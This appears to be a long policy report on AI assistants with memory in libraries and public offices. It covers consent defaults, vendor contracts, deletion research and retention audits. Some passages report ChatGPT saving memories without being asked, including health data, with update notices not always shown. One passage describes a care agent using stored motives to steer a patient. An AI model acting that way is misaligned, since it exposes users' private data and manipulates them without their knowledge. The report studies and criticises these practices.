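*Privacy*, an interpretation of the Library Bill of Rights that the American Library Association last amended in June 2025, says libraries should turn off all nonessential data collection by default. It also says that users should be able to opt in, and to opt out again at any time, and that libraries should keep the data they do collect for the shortest time necessary.

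In its Q&A on confidentiality, the American Library Association says that a chance to opt out isn't enough. Libraries should tell people exactly what they will collect and let them choose before they start using a service. If a library later wants to use personal information in a new way, it has to ask again and treat anyone who doesn't answer as having refused. Under this rule, if a vendor added memory to an assistant patrons already use, the feature would stay off for everyone who didn't respond to the announcement.

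The association also advises libraries to collect only data that meets a demonstrated need and to resist collecting it "just in case." This advice is harder to reconcile with memory software, which stores facts before anyone knows whether they will be needed. For example, it saves the fact that a patron has a car because that might help in a later conversation. An opt-in doesn't remove this conflict, since a patron can agree to data collection that has no particular purpose.

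A library could reduce the conflict by tying memory to a task. The patron might ask the assistant to remember her permit renewal until it is finished, and the software would then need to keep the form number and the deadline but not the details about the car. The Q&A also warns against collecting citizenship and immigration status, which can do great harm if the wrong people get it. On that advice, the library should ask her separately before it stores anything about the permit, even if she has switched memory on.

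The association allows a library to keep extra records to serve disabled users, but a library that does so on an ongoing basis takes on a correspondingly greater duty to keep those records confidential. A large-print preference is well suited to such a record because it is small, it rarely changes, and the man knows it is stored.

### The argument for leaving memory off

The librarians' rule rests on an argument that doesn't depend on libraries:

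1. A person can get a useful answer from the assistant without memory.
2. Most people never change a default setting, so whoever sets it decides for them.
3. A person who never saw a setting hasn't agreed to it.
4. Someone who starts without memory and wants it can switch it on at the next visit, but someone who starts with it can't take back what other people have already read or copied.

If all of this is true, memory should stay off until the user chooses it. Each step is open to challenge.

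Kaneko and colleagues showed in simulations that answers are useful without memory, but noticeably worse. For a person who can't reliably recall what she told the assistant last week, the service may hardly work without memory, and she is also among the people least likely to find the setting that turns it on. An institution that leaves memory off by default therefore has to offer it actively, for instance by having staff mention it when they issue a library card.

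People tend to keep a default setting, whether it is on or off. When American employers enrol new staff in a pension plan automatically, far more of them save than when they have to sign up. By the same logic, if an assistant's memory is off by default, many people who would gain from it will never switch it on, and low take-up wouldn't prove that they didn't want it. It would be better to ask everybody when the question is relevant, with "yes" and "no" equally easy to choose. For example, after a patron has explained her permit, the assistant could ask whether to remember this for next time. Memory should stay off for people who haven't answered yet, because wrongly leaving it off is easier to undo than wrongly keeping a record.

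Research cited in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) suggests that most users assume what they share in one chat stays there. Users who keep typing after a privacy notice mentions memory have therefore not necessarily agreed to it, though a vendor might claim they have.

Any argument for keeping memory off by default should acknowledge that this makes some people repeat painful disclosures. A woman who describes a violent marriage at six visits can't take those conversations back. But she can end the repetition by agreeing to memory once, while nothing she does later will retrieve a memory item that a lawyer has already printed.

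*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven commercial assistants with long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Memory is on by default in all of them except Mistral's.

### Who wrote ChatGPT's memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of ChatGPT's memory its users had asked it to save. The researchers recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The participants obtained copies of their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donated them to the study.

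These histories record each change to the user's saved memories. The researchers found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people and checked the user's message just before each one. In 84 cases, or 4%, the message contained a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "note that". Judging by this method, ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model, check the entries against the legal definitions of personal data. It found personal data in 28% of them. In 7% it found data that European law specially protects, most often about health, and more than half of the participants had at least one such entry. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive facts unless the user asked. Even if all 84 requests had concerned something sensitive, nobody would have requested about 60 of the sensitive entries.

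The 96% figure is more reliable than the 28% figure. A search for key phrases misses some indirect requests, such as "from now on, answer in Spanish", but probably too few to change the result much. Zaman and Hoque got almost the same result from a larger sample of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. They searched in several languages, allowed for misspellings, and found no request for 95% of the entries.

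The 28% figure depends on GPT-4o's judgement, which matched that of human checkers only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. It also depends on a narrow reading of the law. European law counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, so nearly every entry in a named account would qualify. The figure is better read as the share of entries that contain something recognisably personal, such as a name, a job or an illness.

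Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of their entries disclosed something about health, but this seems too high because most of those entries recorded an age, a gender or an occupation. The model that sorted the entries rated 82% of all of them as carrying no privacy risk. A few disclosures were very serious, including one entry that recorded treatment for opioid addiction and another that combined a farmer's age with a rehabilitation programme for severe depression. The researchers changed identifying details before publishing such examples.

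Users may welcome memory entries they did not request. Some leave memory on because they like it, and 77% of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined restated or paraphrased what the user had written. About 9% had weak support or none. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is a fair guess. It would be more harmful to infer in the same way that a user who asks "which form renews a work permit?" is not a citizen.

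The entries in both studies predate OpenAI's introduction of "dreaming", a background process that builds up a user's memory from many conversations. The percentages don't describe this new design, but software that writes memories between conversations gives users even less opportunity to object while it happens.

A library patron who switches on memory can't foresee what it will store. When she agrees in March, she doesn't know that she will ask about bankruptcy in June. The software could instead propose entries and save only those she accepts. A short list at the end of a conversation would do, and it needn't be a nuisance. In the sample that Dash and colleagues studied, conversations that produced any memory entries produced about two on average. The software has to get her approval before it saves anything, because she may not be notified afterward. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT,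 its "memory updated" notice didn't always appear.

### Consent to an office one depends on

A library patron who dislikes the library's terms can ask a librarian instead, but a benefits claimant needs the money and may fear that refusing to let the assistant remember what she tells it will look as if she has something to hide. For this reason, consent is often a weak legal basis for public authorities under British and European data-protection law. They usually have to justify their use of personal data by the tasks the law assigns them.

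A client's consent can't justify very much. A government office must collect information about her income whether or not she agrees, so legislators should decide what it may demand, and her answers belong in her case file. She can decide whether the assistant also remembers that she prefers morning appointments, because that is a matter of convenience.

Someone who depends on a government office for her income shouldn't be able to sign away certain protections, because she is in no position to bargain. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a care agent that stores what motivates a patient, such as his hope of living to see his daughter marry. When the patient says he dislikes his blood-pressure cuff, the agent sympathises and reminds him that he wants to be there for his family. A good nurse might say the same, but an office that can stop someone's income shouldn't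 keep notes on what will make her comply. She agreed to let the assistant remember what she says so that she wouldn't have to repeat herself, and that agreement doesn't cover using the information to persuade her.

A person who declines memory will have to repeat things, but refusing must not otherwise worsen the service. She should have the same place in the queue, the same information and the same access to a human being. The caseworker shouldn't see that she refused. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, a refusal to discuss citizenship became a clue to citizenship, and a field marked "declined memory" could become a similar clue in a fraud investigation.

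An institution can also make it easier for someone to refuse memory. At the end of a conversation, the assistant could write a short summary for her to keep and paste in on her next visit. The office would then hold no memory of her, although a husband who searched her phone might find the note. The assistant could also offer to reword her questions. Dash and colleagues trained small models to do this, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the person who asked. Rewording helps with general questions but not with a claim, where the office has to know whose illness it is.

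Staff users aren't free to refuse either, and their refusal should carry less weight. The city should decide whether the purchasing officer's assistant has memory while he writes contract criteria, because the public has a claim to the record of how he wrote them. But the city's authority over him covers only his work. The American Library Association tells libraries that monitor their staff not to collect data unrelated to work performance, and to let employees see their data and dispute or delete errors. By that standard, the city could store that he values local experience, but not his dialysis appointments.

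### What a contract can settle

A patron's choice binds the library, but in most states the confidentiality statute doesn't bind the vendor, so only the contract can require the vendor to follow that choice. The association advises libraries to make sure that they own their users' data and can audit how vendors collect, keep and access it. It also says that vendors should treat the data as confidential and that the data "cannot be used or shared without the library's permission".

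The same document allows a library to share personal information with a vendor if the patron has given explicit permission, or if the law "or an existing contract" requires it. A contract signed before the product had memory could therefore override the patron's wishes until it expires.

The most detailed recent model is a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the United States federal government. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was drafted for all of the agency's AI contracts. According to Subject to Inquiry (2026), the first draft required contractors to delete government data when the contract ended, including backups and anything derived from the data, and to certify the deletion in writing.

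The agency published a revised draft in June 2026 and took comments until 3 August. The law firm Alston & Bird says the revised clause gives the government ownership of all "Data Inputs and Data Outputs", meaning everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates under the contract. Contractors get a limited licence that the government can revoke. They may not train models on the data, use it to inform business decisions or pass it to third parties.

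This definition suits memory well because a library that adopted the wording would own both the patron's question about her car, which is an input, and the mistaken inference "unemployed", which is an output. Companies have asked the agency to exclude metadata and logs from the definition. If it agrees, a vendor could argue that index entries, and perhaps memory items too, are system data that belong to the vendor. A library that borrows the wording should explicitly name memory items, summaries and index entries.

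The revised draft also leaves out some of the products officials use most, because it doesn't apply to models built into common commercial products. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) gives word processors as an example. Commenters complained that the draft doesn't properly define the term. Copilot works inside Word and Outlook, so a vendor could claim the exception for the assistant that summarises an employee's email by default.

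The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction advises libraries to bar vendors from using patrons' data to train or improve their AI without explicit consent, and from sharing that data with third parties without consent. The table shows what a library could adopt from these examples and what it would need to add for an assistant with memory.

| Subject | Existing model | What to add for memory |
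|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Federal draft of June 2026: the customer owns inputs and outputs | Memory items, summaries and index entries count as outputs |
| Training | Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction: none without explicit consent | No use of memory items to improve the vendor's other products |
| Retention | Wisconsin: a specific period for user data | Separate periods for logs and for memory items |
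| New features | Federal draft of June 2026: 30 days' written notice of material changes | A new memory feature or a changed default counts as material, and starts switched off |
| Legal demands | American Library Association: no sharing without the library's permission | The vendor tells the library before it answers a demand, unless the law forbids this |
| End of the contract | Federal draft of March 2026: deletion, including backups and derived data, with a written certificate | Patrons can first take a copy of what they asked the assistant to keep |
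| Inspection | American Library Association: audits of collection, retention and access | The right to see memory items as well as logs |

The federal draft also requires audit logging, but a log that records the full text of every prompt would preserve the conversations that the retention period is meant to remove. The contract should therefore specify a log that records events, such as "item deleted, 4 May", without the text of the item.

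Even a well-drafted contract can't excuse a vendor from a valid warrant, and a court can suspend its deletion terms, as happened to OpenAI's customers in 2025. The patron isn't a party to the contract, so she may have no claim of her own if the vendor breaks it. The library can demand money or end the contract, but neither undoes a disclosure.

### What a small library can get

Companies told the federal government, one of the largest customers in the world, that its proposed AI contract clause was impractical because it overrides their standard licences and because they couldn't give 30 days' notice of changes. The General Services Administration (GSA) had already made several concessions by June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap on some of the contractor's liability, a chance to fix a breach before the government ends the contract,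 and protection for data the contractor already had. A library system with five branches won't get better terms by making firmer demands.

A library has a better chance of negotiating default settings than some other terms. Keeping memory off until a patron chooses it usually costs the vendor little, and some products, including Copilot, already let an administrator switch it off. The American Library Association assumes that vendors collect more data than they need by default, and recommends that libraries negotiate those defaults and attach a privacy addendum to the contract. The best time to negotiate is before a renewal, when the vendor could still lose the library's business. A one-page addendum could cover training, retention, legal demands and deletion. The library will probably not get the right to inspect the vendor's premises or set its own deletion schedule for backups, and might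 do better to ask for a product whose standard terms say that the vendor stores nothing.

Libraries can also negotiate together. Wisconsin directs schools and libraries that want to vet AI tools to the Student Data Privacy Consortium. The consortium publishes a standard agreement for schools, and one district can adopt the terms that another has already reached with a vendor. A state library or regional cooperative could negotiate similar agreements for public libraries. The Southern Adirondack system, for example, already acts for 30 libraries. A vendor might be more willing to consider a contract addendum from the whole group than from a single library.

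If the vendor still refuses, the association advises libraries to warn users, stop using the service, or both. A library can also take the milder step of buying the assistant but leaving memory off for everyone. It should do this if it can't get a retention period for memory items in writing, and keep "large print" as an ordinary account setting. The patron would then have to explain her situation again in April and in June, and could reasonably complain.

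## What it takes to forget

A library that gets a retention period for memory items into its contract still has to find out what the vendor will do when the period ends. Vendors and researchers use "forget" and "delete" for operations that leave very different amounts behind. The patron's entry "considering bankruptcy" could go in any of these ways:

| Operation | What happens to the entry | Who can still read it |
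|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | The software never writes it | Nobody, though the conversation log may hold her question |
| Expiry | The software erases it after a fixed time | Nobody after that time, if every copy expires |
| Deletion on request | The software erases it when she asks | Anyone who finds a copy that the request missed |
| Cutting the link to her name | The text stays, but her card number goes | Anyone with access, and some of them may work out whose it is |
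| Ceasing to use it | The software stops adding it to prompts | Administrators, investigators and thieves |

When an assistant stops using a stored item, users can easily think the item has been deleted, because the assistant behaves much the same either way. Ding and colleagues call a forget request only a "retrieval edit" if it doesn't reach every derived copy. But *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) counts a message as deleted if the model can no longer read it, and accepts marking it "removed" as one way to do that. Marking is enough for a patron who doesn't want the assistant to mention her debts in front of her husband, but it doesn't protect the message from a subpoena, because the text is still in the database.

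The assistant should stop using some staff memories without deleting them. The city needs the memory "values local experience" as evidence of how it wrote the snow-clearing criteria, but doesn't need it in the prompts for next year's contracts, so it could move the memory to the contract file.

### What a time limit removes

Suppose a library's assistant handles 400 conversations a day. With a 30-day retention limit, the library never holds more than 12,000 of them. Without a limit, it holds 146,000 after one year and 438,000 after three. A thief who copied the database after three years would get about 36 times as many conversations as with the limit.

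The effect on one person may matter more. A patron who uses the assistant twice a month has two conversations on file under the 30-day limit and 72 after three years with no limit. Two conversations may reveal something painful, but 72 describe much of the patron's life.

Suppose the limit covers only the logs, as under Copilot's rules of May 2026, and each conversation also produces one memory item. The library could truthfully tell patrons that it deletes conversations after 30 days, but after three years it would have erased 97% of the conversations and none of the 438,000 memory items.

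### How a library system forgets a loan

Libraries have had practice at deleting records. When a patron borrows a book, the library's software links her record to the book's record so the library knows who has it. After she returns the book, the library no longer needs the link. The American Library Association's *Library Privacy Checklist for Library Management Systems* recommends removing it then, unless she has opted in to keeping her borrowing history. If she later opts out, the checklist recommends deleting the saved history.

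Forgetting who borrowed a book takes little work in Koha, a free library system. According to *Patron Privacy*, a help page from the Koha support company ByWater Solutions, the software replaces the borrower's number in the loan record with the number of a dummy account called the anonymous patron. The library can still count how often people borrowed the book. It can have Koha make the replacement as soon as the book is returned, after a set number of days, or not at all.

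*A Model for Privacy?* (American Libraries, 2022) describes library policies that range from never keeping borrowing history to always keeping it, with some in between that let the patron choose. The University of Illinois Springfield library drops loan information when the borrower returns the item, unless they owe a fee. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee libraries announced that from March 2025 they would anonymise loans older than six months unless the borrower opted in to keeping their history.

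Even here the link between patron and book can survive. Smart Libraries Newsletter's *Smarter Libraries through Technology* (2017) lists several places where it can remain, including the book's own record, the logs a library keeps for crash recovery, and the web server's logs. Koha also has a separate setting that stores the name of the last person to return each item, so that staff can ask about damage. The setting works even if the patron has anonymised her history, and the stored name has no expiry date, although Koha's developers are working on one.

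### Why conversations are harder to separate from their authors

A loan record is mostly a patron number and an item number, so the library can delete the patron number and keep the item number. It can't separate a conversation from the patron this way, because her own words describe her.

Until recently, identifying the person behind a redacted text took patience and some expertise. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model with web search on 125 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, the model found the publication behind six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts,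 and that it regarded the redaction as a courtesy, "not a privacy safeguard".

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had identified themselves online, and asked 15 configurations of language models to name the speaker. The five best each named 47% to 48% of the speakers. Wen and Li then masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had already identified. In 85.3% of these interviews, at least one model still named the speaker. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcript errors.

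Everyone in that test had a public profile. Most library patrons don't, so a stranger with a search engine would have a harder time identifying them. But a husband or an employer already knows the patron and doesn't need a search engine. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) explains that such text identifies people through context and combinations of details, which remain after names are removed.

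A library shouldn't treat cutting the link between patrons and their conversations as forgetting. It can get the statistics it wants by counting conversations by topic and then erasing them. A count such as "fourteen questions about bankruptcy in June" is useful for planning a workshop and identifies nobody, at least in a large enough town.

### A secret that survives its own deletion

Deleting the text works only if the software deletes every copy, and copies are easy to miss. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a derived copy remains. The researchers set up pairs of assistants that differed in a single message. One received an invented secret, such as a code, and the other received a harmless message. The software built a summary of each assistant's memory, and the researchers then deleted the original message.

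They then asked both assistants for the secret. The control had never received it, so a correct answer from the other assistant had to come from the deleted message.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 200 pairs of assistants and then 200 more with unfamiliar wording and types of secret. A single plain question recovered the secret in 68% of cases in the first set and 64% in the second. None of the controls revealed it. The software had deleted the message as instructed, but the summary still contained the secret. Assistants whose memory held only separate messages, with no summary, did not reveal the secret after the deletion.

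Skilled questioning added little. Asking up to ten questions, chosen by a script or a program trained for the purpose, raised recovery to about 74%. Of the 3,088 successful recoveries across all methods, 3,081 came on the first question, so anyone with access to the patron's account could do as well.

The researchers also tested secrets that the memory no longer held whole. Each was a code made of a region, a word and a number, stored as three separate labelled entries along with the rule for joining them. The table gives the share of secrets that each model reproduced exactly, for the familiar and unfamiliar sets of 104 pairs each.

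| What survived the deletion | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 54%, 59% | 100%, 72% | 96%, 97% |
| Only the separate parts | 82%, 62% | 99%, 86% | 92%, 92% |
| The parts without the number | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Nothing traced to the deleted message | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Splitting a secret into parts didn't hide it. Even where the parts without the number scored zero, the models still revealed the region in 66% to 100% of cases. If a patron deleted "considering bankruptcy", the assistant might stop using the word but still reveal that she feared losing her car.

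If an assistant reveals a deleted secret in an answer, its software may store that answer as a new memory. In one set of tests, Qwen revealed 76 secrets. In a fresh session, it repeated all 76 if the software had stored the answers, and 64 if it had stored nothing new. A patron who asks "do you still remember my debts?" to check that the deletion worked could therefore cause the software to store them again. The researchers built a filter that kept a coded fingerprint of each deleted secret and blocked new copies, but it did not affect the old summary.

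The remedy that worked was to delete every summary the software had made from the deleted message and write a new one from the remaining messages. Recovery fell to zero in every test where it had been above zero. The assistants still completed all 100 ordinary tasks the researchers set, though none of those tasks depended on the deleted information.

The 68% is not an estimate for a product that a library could buy. All three models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the secrets were artificial strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. In the main test, the summary was the original messages joined together, which keeps more than a real summary would. The remedy was also easier to apply because the benchmark recorded the source of every summary, which most real systems don't do.

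In other respects the test may understate the problem. It had no comparison group of assistants that kept the secret and never deleted it, so part of the remaining third may be due to a small model's mistakes rather than forgetting. The scoring was also unreliable. In one round, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero because the scoring program looked for the answer in the wrong place, although about three quarters of their replies to questions in the familiar set contained the secret. The controls do show that deleting a message is not the same as deleting the information in it.

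### Tracking what came from what

The researchers deleted records directly, but a patron is more likely to type "please forget what I said about my car". *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that such a request changes nothing in most of the memory systems it tested. A system with no way to delete stores the request as one more message, which adds another mention of her car. Other systems removed too much, or refused to answer any questions.

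Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, uses a stricter rule. When the software deletes a message, it must also delete any reply the model wrote after reading it, because the reply may contain something from the message. The same applies to anything the model wrote after reading that reply. The software records these connections as a chart, with an arrow from each text to everything the model wrote after reading it. To delete a text, it follows the arrows and deletes everything they lead to.

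The chart shows more than a keyword search would. If the patron deletes her March conversation, a search for "work permit" would miss the April reply about a foreign passport, but the chart would show it because the assistant wrote that reply with her March entry in its prompt.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each of whom told an assistant ten facts and then asked it to forget one. An ordinary assistant running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano still answered 96% of questions about the forgotten fact. With DeLLM, it answered 2.5% of them and still answered every question about the other facts. In a smaller test on 20 of the people, she also tried deleting all messages that resembled the request. To forget as thoroughly as DeLLM, this method had to delete so much that correct answers about the other facts fell from 100% to about 26%.

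The chart can't link facts that the user gave separately. If a woman tells the assistant that she lives in Paris and later that she runs along the Seine, deleting the first message leaves the second, which still hints at where she lives. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user everything the software is about to delete and asking her to confirm, as file systems do. She might then notice that the message about the Seine isn't on the list.

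### Destroying the key instead of the text

The software can use a chart of sources to find what to erase in its live database, but copies also remain in backups and in disk space that the database has released but not overwritten. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that when a user deletes a memory from Mem0, a memory program that a library might well build on, the program writes the old text into a separate history table. In their first trial, all three planted secrets were still in Mem0's files after deletion.

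The LinEra system encrypts every item and forgets by destroying keys. It derives the key to a patron's message from a master secret, and the key to a summary from that secret and the keys of every text the model read while writing it. To forget a message, the software changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key. Without that key, nobody can work out the key to any summary that drew on the message, or to anything made from that summary. Those texts become unreadable, even in last month's backup, and the software doesn't have to find them.

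In the researchers' largest test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote summaries and facts from ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets. The researchers deleted the secrets, then tried to recover them as an attacker with every file and the current keys, much as police would with a seized server. After ordinary deletion, they recovered 70 of the 71. When each item had its own unrelated key, they recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into its summaries. With LinEra, they recovered none.

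The system also forgets things nobody asked it to forget. A summary becomes unreadable if the user deletes any message the model saw while writing it, even if the summary contains nothing from that message. If users delete a random 1% of messages, a memory made from four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), while one that depends on 200 messages, directly or through older summaries, has about a 13% chance. In the test, deleting 1% of messages made 73.0% of memories unreadable when the model summarised whole sessions with access to older summaries, and 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time.

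The short notes also produced better answers, even before any deletion, which gives a library a second reason to prefer them. After a deletion, the software can also rewrite lost memories from the messages that remain. Rewriting them for 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and restored the answers to their earlier quality. It would take even less computing to guess which messages had influenced a summary and delete the summary only when one of those messages is deleted, but the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets leaked under that rule.

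Two weaknesses would worry a library. The master secret must stay out of ordinary backups, because an old copy would make all the deleted texts readable again. The system also leaves its chart of sources unencrypted, so anyone who reads the chart can see that the patron deleted something in June and that several other texts depended on it. Under a legal hold, destroying a key would count as destroying the evidence it protects.

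### Backups and trained models

Without a system like this, backups lengthen every retention period. Suppose the vendor backs up its database each night and keeps each backup for 90 days. A conversation that the software deletes after 30 days is still in the latest backup, which lasts another 90. The library's 30-day limit is then a 120-day limit, and 48,000 conversations are stored instead of 12,000. The library should ask the vendor for both the deletion period and the backup period, and tell patrons the total.

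Restoring a backup can also undo deletions. If the vendor's server fails on Friday and is restored from Monday's copy, the items patrons deleted in between come back. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal requirement that a restored memory reflect every deletion made since the backup. The vendor could meet this requirement by keeping a list of the deleted items' numbers, without their text, and deleting those items again after a restore.

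A patron's conversation is harder to remove once a vendor has trained a model on it. The sure way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the model's numbers to weaken the influence, but Ohrimenko notes that people may still be able to extract the information afterwards. Neither DeLLM nor LinEra deals with training, so a library has to rely on the contract term that bars the vendor from training on patrons' conversations.

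### Memories that fade

Another line of research has the software decide what to forget, much as people forget what they don't use. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), from a team at China Mobile, combines gradual fading, deletion on request or for legal reasons, removal of dangerous content, and adjustment to how often the assistant uses an item. Using records from the company's customer-service assistant, the paper reports 8.49% more efficient access to memory, a 29.2% better ratio of useful content to clutter, and the removal of all hazardous content. It also reports keeping more than 70% of high-value business content, so nearly 30% may have been lost. None of these figures measures whether someone could recover a deleted fact from a summary.

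The fading follows a formula from the psychology of memory. The chance of retrieving an item is *e* to the power −λ*t*, where *t* is the time since the assistant last used or reinforced it and λ sets how fast the chance falls. If the chance halves every 30 days, it is one in eight after 90. The formula makes retrieval less likely but does not delete the item from the database.

Each use of an item also restarts its clock. If a patron visits every two weeks and the assistant uses the item "considering bankruptcy" each time, the item's chance of being remembered stays above 72% as long as she keeps coming. The library would remember the patrons who depend on it most for the longest time, including things they told it years before. An expiry date counted from the day the software saved the item avoids this, and a librarian can explain it in one sentence.

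### When somebody needs the record

A claimant asks the benefits office's AI assistant whether she has to report that her sister is staying with her for three weeks. The assistant says no. Five months later the office decides that she should have reported it and asks for £600 back. The office deletes conversations after 90 days, so she can't show what the assistant told her.

Here a short retention limit protects the office from its own mistake. GOV.UK Chat's 12 months seems long compared with a library's 30 days, but it would have kept the record long enough for her. An office that gives advice about entitlements has a good reason to keep that advice for as long as it can demand repayment on the same point. It should keep the advice in her claim file, where she can ask for it, without letting the assistant continue to use it.

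She could also keep her own copy, as borrowers in Milwaukee can. Those who opt in can download their loan history as a file, and UWM Libraries advise them to do so before they leave the university, which purges its own copy. A text file is weak evidence if the office suspects that she has edited it, so the office could keep a fingerprint of each conversation, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a letter. The researchers used the same technique to recognise deleted secrets. If her copy produces the same code, it is genuine. The office would hold no readable record of what she asked, provided it computed the code with a secret key so that nobody could test guesses against it.

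But people rarely know at the time that they will need proof later. The claimant thought she had a clear answer, so she had no reason to save anything. The download can therefore add to a sensible retention period but can't replace one.

The other case concerns future historians. A historian in 2090 would learn a great deal from what the residents of one town asked their library in the year its largest factory closed. If the library erases everything after 30 days, that record is lost, and a count of topics would not replace it.

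The loss is real, but the argument for keeping the conversations is weak. Patrons asked questions to get answers and were promised confidentiality, and the re-identification tests suggest that removing their names wouldn't keep that promise. Sealing the record for decades doesn't fully keep it either. Boston College's Belfast Project interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland who expected their interviews to stay secret until they died. In 2011, American prosecutors subpoenaed some of the interviews on behalf of the British authorities, and after a long court fight the college had to hand some over.

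A library could instead ask patrons, at the end of a conversation, whether they want to donate it to the local archive. The archive would get fewer conversations and a less typical selection, since people in trouble would mostly refuse, but historians are used to working with what people chose to leave behind.

### Erasure, public tasks and archives in European law

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have data about themselves erased "without undue delay" in certain situations, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. Ameur and colleagues point out that for an assistant's memory, the hard part is erasing what the system inferred from a message.

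The right to erasure doesn't apply to the extent that the organisation needs the data for a legal duty, a task in the public interest, the exercise of official authority, or legal claims. It also doesn't apply to data needed for archiving in the public interest, if erasure would make the archive's purpose impossible to achieve or seriously harm it.

The test in each of these is whether the data is needed. A council that has refused a claim must be able to explain the refusal, so it can keep the file even if the claimant wants it erased. But it can decide the claim and defend its decision without the assistant's memory item "unemployed, worried about rent", so it would struggle to show that it needs the item, and the claimant should be able to have it erased.

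According to the regulation's preamble, the archiving exception is meant for bodies with a legal duty to select and preserve records of lasting value, so a job centre can't use it to keep three years of old chats just by labelling them an archive. A real archive must still hold as little personal data as its purpose allows, and replace names with codes where that is compatible with the purpose. Legislators adopted the rule on codes in 2016, before anyone could use a language model to identify a person from a transcript in four minutes.

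Under Article 18, a person can ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim. The organisation must then store the data and, with few exceptions, do nothing else with it unless she agrees. The claimant with the £600 demand could have saved her conversation this way only by asking within the 90 days, but the office's demand arrived two months after they ended.

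## How a retention policy can be audited

If a library promises that its assistant forgets conversations after 30 days, a patron who asked it about bankruptcy can't confirm this herself. Her settings page may show only part of what the vendor holds, and the assistant may give an incomplete answer if she asks what it remembers. Someone with more access or more time has to check for her. The American Library Association's *Privacy Audits* defines such a check as procedures that ensure an organisation's practices support its promises about privacy and confidentiality.

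For an assistant with memory, an auditor has to establish five things:

- what the library and the vendor store, including summaries, index entries and backups;
- that every item disappears by the date the policy sets;
- that deleting an item on request also removes the copies made from it;
- that the system records who looks at stored information;
- that someone has written down the reason for each exception, such as a legal hold.

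An audit has to start with an inventory, because nobody can check whether a copy has expired if they don't know it exists. Public bodies often don't have one. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools three years after the state comptroller had recommended improvements. For libraries, the Library Freedom Project's *Running a Data Collection Audit for a Public Library* (2026) suggests that staff list every operation that might collect information about patrons, then ask where the data is stored, who can see it, how long it is kept, how staff delete it, and whether any backup or log holds a duplicate. Staff record what actually happens, which may differ from the policy.

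A library can have a legitimate reason to keep an item past its retention limit. WNYLRC, a library council in western New York, advises that a public library must preserve security footage someone has requested, even after its retention period has passed. The library still can't disclose the footage without the patron's written permission, a subpoena or a court order. The same reasoning would apply to a patron's conversation with an assistant. An auditor who finds a 200-day-old conversation in a system with a 30-day limit therefore needs a register of holds that gives each one's case number, starting date and approver. If the conversation isn't on the register, the deletion program probably missed it. A gag order like the one the FBI served on Library Connection might forbid the library to explain a hold even to an auditor, so the register may need sealed entries that only the library's lawyer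 can open.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as policies, contracts and certificates | What the institution and the vendor have promised | Whether anyone keeps the promise |
| Inspection of the live system | Which items exist today and how old they are | Copies in places the auditor can't open |
| Logs | When the software deleted an item and who opened one | Events the software doesn't log, which in May 2026 included every change to Copilot's memory |
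| Questions asked through test accounts | Whether the assistant still reveals deleted information | Information that the vendor keeps but the assistant doesn't use |

Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain, but an auditor who relies on them alone can miss a whole service. In 2016, Santa Cruz Public Libraries in California began experimenting with Gale Analytics on Demand, which combined patrons' addresses and the dates of their last loans with marketing data about their households. The Santa Cruz County civil grand jury, a panel of citizens that examines local government, investigated. Its report, *Patron Privacy at Santa Cruz Public Libraries* (2019), found that the library's public notice, "Information We Keep About You", left out the data the service returned. Those data covered more than 300 factors per household, including income and spending habits.

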